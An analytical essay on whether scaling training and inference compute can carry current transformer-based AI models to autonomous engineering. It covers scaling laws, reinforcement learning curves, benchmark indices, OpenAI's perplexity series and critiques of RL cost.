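# How far more compute can take current AI models towards autonomous engineering

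## The question, the argument and the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) models have become more capable as developers have used more computation to train and run them. Proponents of scaling expect this trend, if it continues long enough, to produce models that can do engineering work without human correction. Founding and running a company is perhaps the hardest example, because it also requires deciding what is worth building and waiting months for customers to show whether that decision was right.

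By 2026, agents (AI models that act through software tools) could finish very large programming jobs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated the 535,496 lines of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript code, into the programming language Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that the job would have taken a small team of engineers a full year. He works for Anthropic, whose Claude model did the translating, and he spent most of those 11 days watching the agents' output and correcting the process.

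There is much less evidence of AI agents running companies. The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026) describes start-ups with no employees, one of which already has a drug in animal testing. But people founded these companies, and one founder warns that checking the agents' work and setting them new tasks is exhausting. Agents that work as managers have had modest results. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café still makes no profit and has fewer than 10 purchases on most days. An AI-run shop in San Francisco spent almost 40% of its $100,000 budget in five months, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), and Andon Labs, the start-up behind it, had to step in several times over labour law.

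Andon Labs also installed an AI-run vending machine in Anthropic's office, and the company's co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he does not think humans could do much better. He is not a neutral judge, but current models may well be able to run a business that small. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the start-up Skyfall was planning a larger test, in which it would buy an existing company and give an AI real authority over it. None of these is a substantial company that an agent founded and ran alone, though an unreported one may exist. The difference between the translation of Bun and the café could be one of degree, which more computation would close, or it could be due to something that today's models lack altogether.

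### Basic terms

Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run a model. Researchers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) reports that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI announced in May 2020, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for 24 hours, so the total is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

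Most of that compute went into pretraining, the first stage of a model's training. The model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers (parameters) arranged in layers. It takes in text and predicts the next piece. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text, then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. Developers repeat this over trillions of pieces of data, according to 80,000 Hours' October 2026 overview, *Will we have AGI by 2030?* With more compute, they can use more parameters, more data, or both.

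In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, a scorer rates the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The scorer may be a person. Developers turned raw text predictors into usable chatbots by having human raters pick the more helpful answers and training the models on those ratings. The scorer may also be an automatic check, such as a comparison with the known answer to a mathematical problem. In that case, the model writes out a chain of reasoning, and training reinforces the chains that reach the correct answer. According to 80,000 Hours, this did not seem to work before 2023 because the individual steps were so unreliable that too few chains succeeded for training to reinforce.

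Inference compute is the compute used to run a trained model. Developers or users can use more of it by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem a hundred times and taking the most common answer.

An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a goal, the model chooses an action (run a command, edit a file, send an email), the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Small differences in reliability at each step compound over the loop. If a job has 20 steps and any error is fatal, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%. Real agents can sometimes notice and repair their errors, so this calculation underestimates their success rate, but it helps explain why steady improvement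 in a model can look like sudden improvement in an agent.

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 forecast by the research group Epoch AI for Google DeepMind, relies heavily on benchmarks but warns that they may leave out the human tasks that are hardest for AI.

"Current architectures" is the loosest of these terms. It covers large transformer networks that are pretrained on text and other data, trained further by RL and run as agents with tools. The transformer is a network design from 2017 that lets a model weigh the earlier pieces of a text against one another when it predicts the next. Strictly, an architecture is only the design of the network. Developers added RL on reasoning to the same networks only in 2024, when OpenAI trained its existing GPT-4o model this way to produce o1. GPT-4 had done slightly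 better than guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions that people with doctorates in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly cannot. OpenAI's o1 scored about 70%, roughly the experts' level. A claim in 2023 that current architectures could not reach that score would have been true of the training methods then in use but not of the network design.

It is debatable whether that jump counts as scaling. Epoch AI gives three reasons to count it: many researchers had predicted that models would need to make better use of inference compute, the method began to work once models were large enough, and more RL compute then brought further gains. But it concedes that such breakthroughs are hard to predict from existing results.

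The answer depends on what counts as a current architecture. If the term covers every future way of training a transformer, it is hard to see what could show that current architectures fall short. If it covers only the methods of 2023, developers have already moved beyond current architectures. A reasonable middle course is to count the methods developers use in late 2026, such as RL on reasoning, as current, and to treat a later method as a departure if it is as novel as RL on reasoning was. Some cases will still be unclear. For example, 80,000 Hours mentions research on models that continually update their parameters, which could be classed either way.

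Tasks can also be verifiable or open-ended. "Make this test pass" is verifiable, because a program can check success within seconds. "Find a product people will pay for" is open-ended, because whoever takes it on must choose part of the goal, and the results come late and are ambiguous. Poor sales in the first month, for example, might be due to the product, the price or the location. A task's length doesn't determine which kind it is. Translating Bun was an enormous job, but its test suite of a million assertions worked whatever language the program was written in, so the agents could check their progress at any point.

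Reinforcement learning (RL) needs a score, which verifiable tasks provide quickly and open-ended tasks provide slowly or not at all. In what 80,000 Hours considers the strongest case against rapid progress, this difference means that models may become superhuman at well-defined problems but stay poor at ill-defined ones. The difference is also the reason for having models run vending machines. Anthropic describes its office shop as a preliminary test of whether AI can manage and acquire economic resources, reasoning that a model's economic usefulness depends on working for days or weeks without human intervention.

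### Origins of the scaling hypothesis

Before language models existed, people already expected computation to matter more than clever design. Decades ago, the roboticist Hans Moravec extrapolated the growth of computing power and concluded that systems somewhat below human level would first become feasible in the 2020s.

The best-known statement of the general idea is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton. Sutton looks back over 70 years of AI research and finds that search and learning beat methods built on human knowledge in several fields. Chess researchers tried to build in human understanding of the game, but a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. Go followed about 20 years later, with a program that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems that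 contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

Sutton's explanation is that the compute available during one research project is roughly constant, so adding human knowledge is the obvious way to improve a program. Over a slightly longer period, compute becomes much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the rest. He names search and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

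Sutton's lesson is a generalisation from selected cases, though the cases are striking. A new architecture that used compute better than the transformer would fit the lesson equally well. Sutton ends by asking for agents that can discover as humans do, rather than agents that contain what humans have discovered. That goal is slightly at odds with pretraining on human writing.

A year later Gwern, an independent writer, responded to GPT-3 with a more specific claim, the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all the tasks and data. In the weak version, which he attributed to DeepMind, compute is important but researchers must still invent the components of intelligence one by one. GPT-3's results supported the strong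 version. The model was 117 times the size of GPT-2, and its error had fallen about as much as the trend from smaller models implied. It could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its input, though nobody had designed it to do so.

Gwern argues that predicting text can lead to something like intelligence, based on the errors that remain as a model improves. A model's error can be measured in bits per character, the information it still lacks about each next letter. Guessing at random gives an error of 8 bits. Learning how often each letter occurs lowers that to about 5, and learning spelling and common phrases lowers it further. Humans reach about 0.7, by the estimate he uses. Knowing whether "Janelle" takes "he" or "she" lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits on average, though any human reader would notice the mistake. Once a model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining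 errors depend increasingly on facts, causes and people's intentions, so it would have to learn about those to keep improving.

Gwern had long found this argument too neat. It shows what a model with a low enough error would have to know, but not that training will reach that error. The data might run out first, the model might have to be absurdly large, or the architecture might stop improving at a poor level. GPT-3 persuaded him that these obstacles were further off than he had thought. He wrote that he did not know what abilities the next fall in error would bring, and knew of no one who did. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), he judged that the hypothesis was holding up, and recalled that the common reaction to GPT-3's release had been disappointment.

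### The argument in four premises

To get from these ideas to a forecast about engineering, one needs something like the following.

1. More compute reliably makes models better at what developers train them on.
2. Those gains carry over to long, open-ended work.
3. Compute, or its equivalent in efficiency, will keep growing for long enough.
4. No ability that such work needs lies beyond current architectures.

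The conclusion is that continued scaling will give models autonomous engineering competence, which is the ability to build and maintain a working system from a vaguely stated technical goal without human correction.

The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had a probability of 80% and they were independent, the probability that all four are true would be 41%. The premises are surely not independent, so this figure only illustrates why the argument should not be judged by its best-supported premise. If a premise is false, machines might still come to do this work through a new architecture, in which case the forecast would be correct although the argument for it had failed.

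The claim about training has the most direct support, since researchers have fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its compute. But that error measures how well the model predicts text, which is quite different from doing a job. Epoch AI claims more narrowly that once performance on a task has begun to improve substantially with scale, it tends to keep improving predictably. This is little help in forecasting performance on tasks where models have barely begun to improve.

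Most of the disagreement is about the step to open-ended work. In favour of models making that step, 80,000 Hours points out that o1 got better at legal reasoning although OpenAI does not seem to have trained it for that, and that judging a business strategy is easier than devising one, so models could score each other's attempts. The argument against is that open-ended work offers few quick, trustworthy scores. A model that grades strategies can be wrong about them, and its mistakes may take a year to show in the market. Even very high scores on automatically scored benchmarks cannot settle this disagreement.

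"Its equivalent in efficiency" refers to better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute. 80,000 Hours estimates that if training compute grows fourfold each year and algorithms make it go three times as far, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Epoch AI considers continued growth feasible until 2030, and 80,000 Hours expects bottlenecks around then. Epoch AI says it is unclear how much more scaling general, human-level AI would take, so a few more years of growth may or may not be enough.

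The claim that nothing essential is missing is the hardest to test, because no list of successes can establish it. Critics can suggest abilities that may be missing, such as learning from small amounts of data or retaining what one learns on the job. But a model may do poorly at one of these because current architectures cannot support it, or because the model had too little compute or the wrong training, and it is hard to tell which from a single model's failure. Results from successive models are more informative. If a weakness shrinks as compute grows, that is some evidence for scaling, but if it persists through several large increases, that is some evidence against it.

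## Training compute and the error of a language model

Pretraining is the easiest place to check the premise that more compute reliably makes models better at what developers train them on, because the pretraining task is simple to score. The model reads some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 4.6 if it was 1%. Scaling laws predict the average loss over a large body of text that the model has not seen.

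Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so it measures the same error. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Gwern's bits per character also measure this error, but with a different logarithm and a smaller unit of text.

### Two scaling laws

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes on different amounts of text. They found that the loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C, as long as nothing else was holding the model back:

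L(N) = (N_c/N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c/D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c/C)^0.050

N_c, D_c and C_c are constants that the researchers fitted to their results. In a power law, multiplying the input by a given factor always changes the output by the same proportion. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

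These formulas cannot hold indefinitely, since they let the loss fall to zero, and no model could predict every name in a novel it has not read. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that most of any increase in compute should go into larger models, with the best size growing as C^0.73, which turned out to be poor advice. GPT-3, for example, had that balance, with 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

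Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), at DeepMind, revised both points in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from using only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. A and B set the size of these extra losses, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

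A second equation, C ≈ 6ND, links the formula to compute. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For GPT-3, the equation gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, which agrees with the total Gwern reported.

With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to be trained on less data. The formula implies that the best way to use more compute is to increase model size and data by roughly the same proportion, so four times the compute should go to about twice the parameters and twice the tokens. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its predecessor, Gopher, had used a similar amount of compute with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla, and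 Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

### A worked example

Chinchilla's size and data are also a convenient starting point for calculating how more compute affects the predicted loss. The size penalty is 406.4 divided by (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34, which is 0.0835. The data penalty is 410.7 divided by (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28, which is 0.1632. Adding both to E gives a predicted loss of 1.937.

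Suppose a developer has 100 times the compute and splits the increase evenly between parameters and tokens, using ten times as many of each. The size penalty shrinks by a factor of 10^0.34, or 2.19, and the data penalty by a factor of 10^0.28, or 1.91. The predicted loss falls to 1.814. The table continues the calculation for two further increases of the same kind, and its last column uses a later refit of the constants.

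| Compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Fall from the row above | Predicted loss, 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | – | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.123 | 1.886 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1.752 | 0.061 | 1.848 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁹ | 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 1.722 | 0.031 | 1.831 |

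Each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about half as much as the one before. The first lowers perplexity from 6.9 to 6.1, and the last only from 5.8 to 5.6. Improvement in pretraining is therefore "reliable" in the sense that the loss falls by a predictable amount, but that amount shrinks with each hundredfold increase.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) did the refit in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt*, using data they reconstructed from the original paper's plots. They found that the published constants did not fit those data well, and that the stated margins of error were far too narrow for the number of models Hoffmann and colleagues could have trained. The refit gives E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37.

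The change in E is perhaps the most important. With the original constants, the first hundredfold increase in compute takes the predicted loss to 1.814, slightly below the refit's estimate of the lowest loss any model can reach. In both versions, more compute lowers the loss, with diminishing gains. They differ in how much further the loss can fall, although they are based on the same experiments, and both extrapolate far beyond the largest model in those experiments. I would therefore not rely on any estimate of how close current models are to the minimum loss.

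### From lower error to useful ability

The formula has no term for skill at programming or running a company, so a developer can predict that the loss will fall by 0.12 without knowing what the new model will be able to do.

As in Gwern's pronoun example, the tokens that matter for a given ability may be too rare to move the average loss much. Suppose that one token in a thousand depends on doing some arithmetic correctly. If the model's loss on those tokens falls from 2.3 to 0.1, the probability it assigns to the right answer rises from about 10% to about 90%, but the average loss falls by only 0.0022, which is too small to notice on a chart.

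The way tasks are scored can also make gradual improvement look sudden, because errors compound within a single answer as they do over an agent's steps. If a program runs only when every decision in it is correct, a model's score can stay near zero and then rise sharply, even though its skill improves steadily.

An average over many tasks hides these jumps because they happen at different points. Some tasks need 5 correct decisions, some need 500, and some depend on knowledge that models learn early. As a model improves, it goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a few tasks at a time, so the average rises smoothly.

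This helps to explain Epoch AI's claim that a task that has started improving with scale tends to keep improving predictably. Researchers can't easily tell where a model is on the curve until it gets some answers right. For example, a model that solves 1% of problems and one that solves 0.001% will probably both score zero on a test of 50 questions, although the first is much closer to success.

In 2025, Epoch cited proving a substantial new theorem autonomously as an example of a task on which models had not yet improved much with scale. By November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that one of its models had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Extrapolation from benchmarks could not have predicted when this would happen. Epoch presents its forecasts as a minimum for this reason, correctly in this case.

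The forecasts could also be too high. Benchmarks have gaps in what they cover, and Epoch acknowledges that developers may also fit their models too closely to the tests. It replies that developers did the same with earlier benchmarks, and solving those still coincided with real progress. This argument is reasonable for programming, where Epoch cites some evidence that benchmark scores track practical results. It is less reassuring for founding a company, because there are hardly any benchmarks to extrapolate.

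### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is informative only for a while, because at first every model scores near zero and later every good model scores near 100%. Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its statistical model gives each AI model a number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. Epoch chooses all these numbers together to match the known scores as closely as possible. This allows it to compare GPT-4 with later models that never took the same tests, because other models took tests from both periods.

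Epoch set the scale's arbitrary units by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5. A ten-point gain does not correspond to a particular amount of extra work a model could do, and the scale does not mark the point at which a model could work as an engineer.

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch gives scores of 125.8 for GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024) and 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025). Its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, gives a score of 167. Epoch estimates that the best score has grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

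The ECI measures finished models, which have been through RL and can reason at length before answering, while the scaling laws describe the loss of the base model after pretraining alone. Comparing the two over the same years would show how much of the improvement in finished models came from better pretraining, but until recently outsiders had no figures for the base models of any leading developer.

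### OpenAI's perplexity series

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Log-perplexity is the same quantity as the average loss L.

The test data are part of OpenAI's internal code. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* (2026) describes them as a fixed snapshot that the company held out of training. Code is much more repetitive than ordinary prose, so the figures are lower than those in the worked example and are not comparable with them.

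GPT-3.5 has a log-perplexity of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a later model, which Pachocki does not name, about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%.

Pachocki associates each level with new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use a written chain of reasoning productively. Models below 0.8 brought large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI's researchers had been testing their models on open mathematical problems for more than a year. When they switched to the model at 0.76, it began to produce what Pachocki calls "groundbreaking results".

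He expects further major abilities to appear as the loss falls from about 0.70 to 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. Gwern wrote much the same in 2020 about the successors to GPT-3. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. So far, no one has been able to use the record of what happened at each level of loss to predict what will happen at the next.

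It is also unclear how much the lower loss contributed to the mathematics. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviewed the post in his newsletter thezvi, accepts Pachocki's account of events but points out that everything about these models has been improving. A new model usually comes with new RL and data as well as a better base model. A fairer test would compare models with the same log-perplexity but different later training.

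Microsoft has made such a comparison more feasible. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on the same test data and obtained 0.819, close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If perplexity is as informative as Pachocki believes, similar further training should make MAI-2 Base about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Is the shape of the curve real?

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes OpenAI's chart as confirmation from a leading developer that pretraining is still improving. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, points out that the improvement was uneven. He sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model, which he puts at about the level of GPT-5.5. He sees improvement resuming with GPT-5.3, a very large gain between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and a further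 gap to an unreleased model.

These two readings are compatible. Raschka is right that the end of a plateau is good evidence against a permanent limit. But someone who looked only at the models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, leaving out GPT-4.5, might well have concluded that pretraining had reached its limit.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz, reporting this in thezvi, doubts it but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small. A small sample makes each figure less certain, but every model in the series was tested on the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all the figures in a similar way and would probably not create a plateau followed by a steep fall.

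A systematic bias would be more serious. OpenAI chose to report results on code, and concedes in a footnote that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of what those models trained on. Recent models could have the opposite problem. If OpenAI increased the share of code in its training data in 2026, or added code that resembles its own, the fall in log-perplexity would overstate how much the models had improved at predicting text in general. A second series on ordinary prose would help to show whether this happened.

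The tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, may also distort the figures. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and some readers of the chart suspect that the figures do not correct for this. If the new tokenizer divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens, each token carries more information and is harder to predict, so a model that would have scored 0.82 with the old tokenizer scores 0.91 with the new one. The chart would then not show an improvement from 0.91 to 0.82.

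This could make the years after GPT-4 look flatter than they were. It would not explain why the curve stayed flat from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and then fell, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests that developers may need to report bits per byte instead, which does not depend on the tokenizer.

My own guess would be that the broad shape is real and that its exact proportions are not worth much. — 

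### What the flat years imply

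## Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and agent tools

The best ECI score rose by about 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while OpenAI's base models, apart from GPT-4.5, barely improved. Much of that rise probably came from the compute developers spent after pretraining on RL with automatic scores, on longer or repeated reasoning by the finished model, and on agents that use tools over many steps.

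### One step of reinforcement learning

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set-up. The training program picks 48 mathematical problems and has the model attempt each one 16 times, for a total of 768 attempts. An attempt can be about 14,000 tokens long, and most of those tokens are reasoning. A checker scores every attempt automatically.

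Next, the program subtracts the problem's average score from each attempt's score. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. The program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, and starts a new batch.

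If all 16 attempts fail or all 16 succeed, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues leave such problems out of the calculation, and they permanently drop any problem that the model gets right at least 90% of the time. RL therefore needs a large supply of problems that the model can solve sometimes. It also needs a checker that takes little compute to run and is hard to pass with a wrong solution, because if a test suite misses a certain kind of bug, training will reward programs that contain it.

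In reinforcement learning, long tasks produce far fewer scores than short ones for the same compute. If an agent uses 10 million tokens on a job that would take an engineer a week, it receives one score. The same number of tokens would cover about 700 attempts at a mathematical problem, each with its own score. A single score is also not enough to identify which of the agent's thousands of decisions were good, so training requires many attempts. Developers can score intermediate steps, such as whether each component passes its tests, but only where such tests exist.

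Some tasks also take a fixed amount of calendar time. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues had 7,400 steps. If each step had to wait a week for customers to respond, the run would take 142 years. Their system allows eight steps to overlap, which would reduce this to about 18 years.

### Do the training curves flatten?

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding out how accuracy grows with RL compute. They fitted this curve:

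R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the success rate on problems held out of training, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 2, roughly the value they found for their best method, the model has made 80% of its gain at twice C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

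The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. But each fit holds for only one model and one set of training problems. A larger model overtook the smaller one's results with a sixth of the RL compute, and longer attempts slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. In one comparison, even a small numerical fix in one layer of the network raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. A plateau in one run therefore doesn't establish the limit of RL, because the developer can start a new run with a better base model or harder problems.

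Developers' own reports from 2026 show no ceiling on the gains from RL yet. Meta reported in April that the accuracy of its Muse Spark model grew log-linearly with RL steps, so each doubling of the steps added about the same number of percentage points. Accuracy also rose on tasks that were not in the training set. Microsoft AI (2026) aimed for "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps" with its model MAI-Thinking-1. Both companies have an interest in showing that their methods work. Accuracy also can't exceed 100%, and the middle of an S-shaped curve looks like a straight line when steps are plotted on a logarithmic scale, so these results are compatible with a ceiling at higher step counts.

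Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two forms by training one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics with some programming. They fitted both forms to the first 200 steps and then trained for 150 more, which nearly doubled the compute. The scores of the copy trained only on mathematics stayed close to the straight line, but the other copy's scores levelled off, so the straight line increasingly overpredicted them. Scores can therefore level off, depending on the training mixture, but a doubling of compute on a fairly small model is weak evidence of where a flagship model would level off.

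In the same experiments, RL on mathematics reliably improved performance in mathematics. On other tasks, the same training data often improved one of the two models, Qwen and Google's Gemma, and made the other worse. Leading developers train larger models on a much wider range of tasks, so their results may well be more consistent, as Meta's are. Still, RL on verifiable tasks may not improve performance on everything else.

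### Longer reasoning and repeated attempts

Models trained with RL can reason for much longer than earlier ones. 80,000 Hours estimates that GPT-4o could usefully think for about a minute and o1 for the equivalent of about an hour. The extra time lets a model try an approach, notice that it fails and start again.

Tools make it easier for a model to notice its mistakes. An agent that has written a program can run it and read the error message, which is better evidence than its own opinion of the code. Every action and result adds tokens, so an agent's work also takes a lot of inference compute. A model can take in only so much text at once, about 1 million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol according to Ord. Beyond that, the agent has to continue from a summary of its earlier work, and Ord guesses that extra reasoning then brings somewhat smaller gains.

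Developers can also spend inference compute on repeated attempts. If each of k attempts independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. With a perfect checker to pick out a success, the chance of solving the problem is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
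| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

The formula applies to a single problem, and its result is far too optimistic if one uses a success rate averaged over many problems. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, the Qwen model tested by Cheng and colleagues succeeded in 3.8% of attempts before RL. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, it solved 34% of the puzzles, because it had almost no chance on most of them. If it had had a 3.8% chance on every puzzle, it would have solved practically all of them. RL on mathematics raised the success rate per attempt to 9.9% and the share of puzzles solved within 1,024 attempts to 51%.

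On mathematical benchmarks, RL more often raised the success rate of a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. The trained model used fewer different approaches per problem, so ordinary successes became more frequent but some rare ones were lost.

### Selection without a checker

Suppose an agent writes 100 business plans, of which 10 would succeed. A perfect judge will pick one of the 10. A judge who is right 90% of the time about good and bad plans alike will approve 9 of the good plans and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so a plan picked from those approved has a 50% chance of succeeding. A judge who is right only 60% of the time will approve 6 good plans and 36 bad ones, which lowers the chance to 14%. Picking a plan at random gives a 10% chance.

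Writing 1,000 plans instead of 100 would not change these percentages. A judge might do better by ranking the plans and choosing the top one, but that plan may rank first because the judge missed its flaws. Voting doesn't help much either. It works for a mathematical problem if the right answer is the most common one, but no two business plans will be the same.

Testing a plan in the market is a better check, but it is slow, and a founder can't return to the same starting point for the next attempt. More inference compute can therefore produce many more ideas for open-ended work without much improving the choice among them. Even if judging a strategy is easier than devising one, in this example a judge who is right 90% of the time achieves less than half the gain of a perfect judge.

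Even with a perfect checker, repeated attempts become expensive as tasks get longer. *Agent economics*, a forum post from 2026, assumes that an agent's chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount. If that amount is 4 hours, an 8-hour task takes 4 attempts on average and a 40-hour task takes 1,024. A person's cost grows only in proportion to the hours. The model is too pessimistic for agents that can keep the finished parts of a failed attempt, but it shows why restarting until an attempt succeeds is a poor way to complete a week-long task.

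Developers can also divide the work among several agents. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that Muse Spark has a mode in which subagents reason about different parts of a task in parallel. This saves time when the parts are fairly independent, but otherwise the agents need to know what the others are doing. Ord points out that ten agents with 900,000 tokens of reasoning each could not read all of one another's work, so they would have to exchange summaries.

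### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025) makes the most detailed argument that these methods will soon become too expensive. It starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, which show accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while using 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The gain from RL was about half as large, so matching the gain from inference would take a second 100-fold increase in RL compute, or about 10,000 times as much in total.

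Ord cites estimates that a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute improves a model about as much as a thousandfold increase in inference compute. RL compute has to grow by twice as many orders of magnitude as inference compute for the same gain, so matching that improvement through RL would take a millionfold increase. Each GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times as much pretraining compute as the one before.

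The likely reason is that RL may give the model only one score after thousands of tokens, while pretraining corrects it at every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

RL nevertheless improved models for little extra compute at first, because developers had used so little on it before. According to Khatri and colleagues, the RL for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. If a developer raises RL from 1% to 10% of the pretraining compute, the total grows from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had matched its pretraining compute by July 2025. Ord thought other developers could perhaps increase RL tenfold once more and would then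 have to rely on inference.

Inference has a different drawback, which is that the developer pays for it with every answer, whereas it pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users. If a training run costs $100 million and the model gives a billion answers, training adds 10 cents to each. But $3 of reasoning per answer adds $3 to each, however many people use the model. Ord had earlier found that most of the improvement from a base model to a reasoning model came from longer reasoning, about 30 times longer in his example.

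In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) he writes that all forms of compute scaling yield steady gains from exponentially growing inputs, and so cannot continue forever. That matches the scaling laws for pretraining. His complaint about RL is that its inputs have to grow much faster than those of other methods.

### Falling prices and larger tasks

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of this but doubts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord read the slopes from a handful of points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In the comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of an older one, although at much lower compute than OpenAI used. Epoch adds that RL makes some tasks possible that the earlier model could not do with any amount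 of inference, so for those tasks the gain from RL has no equivalent in inference compute.

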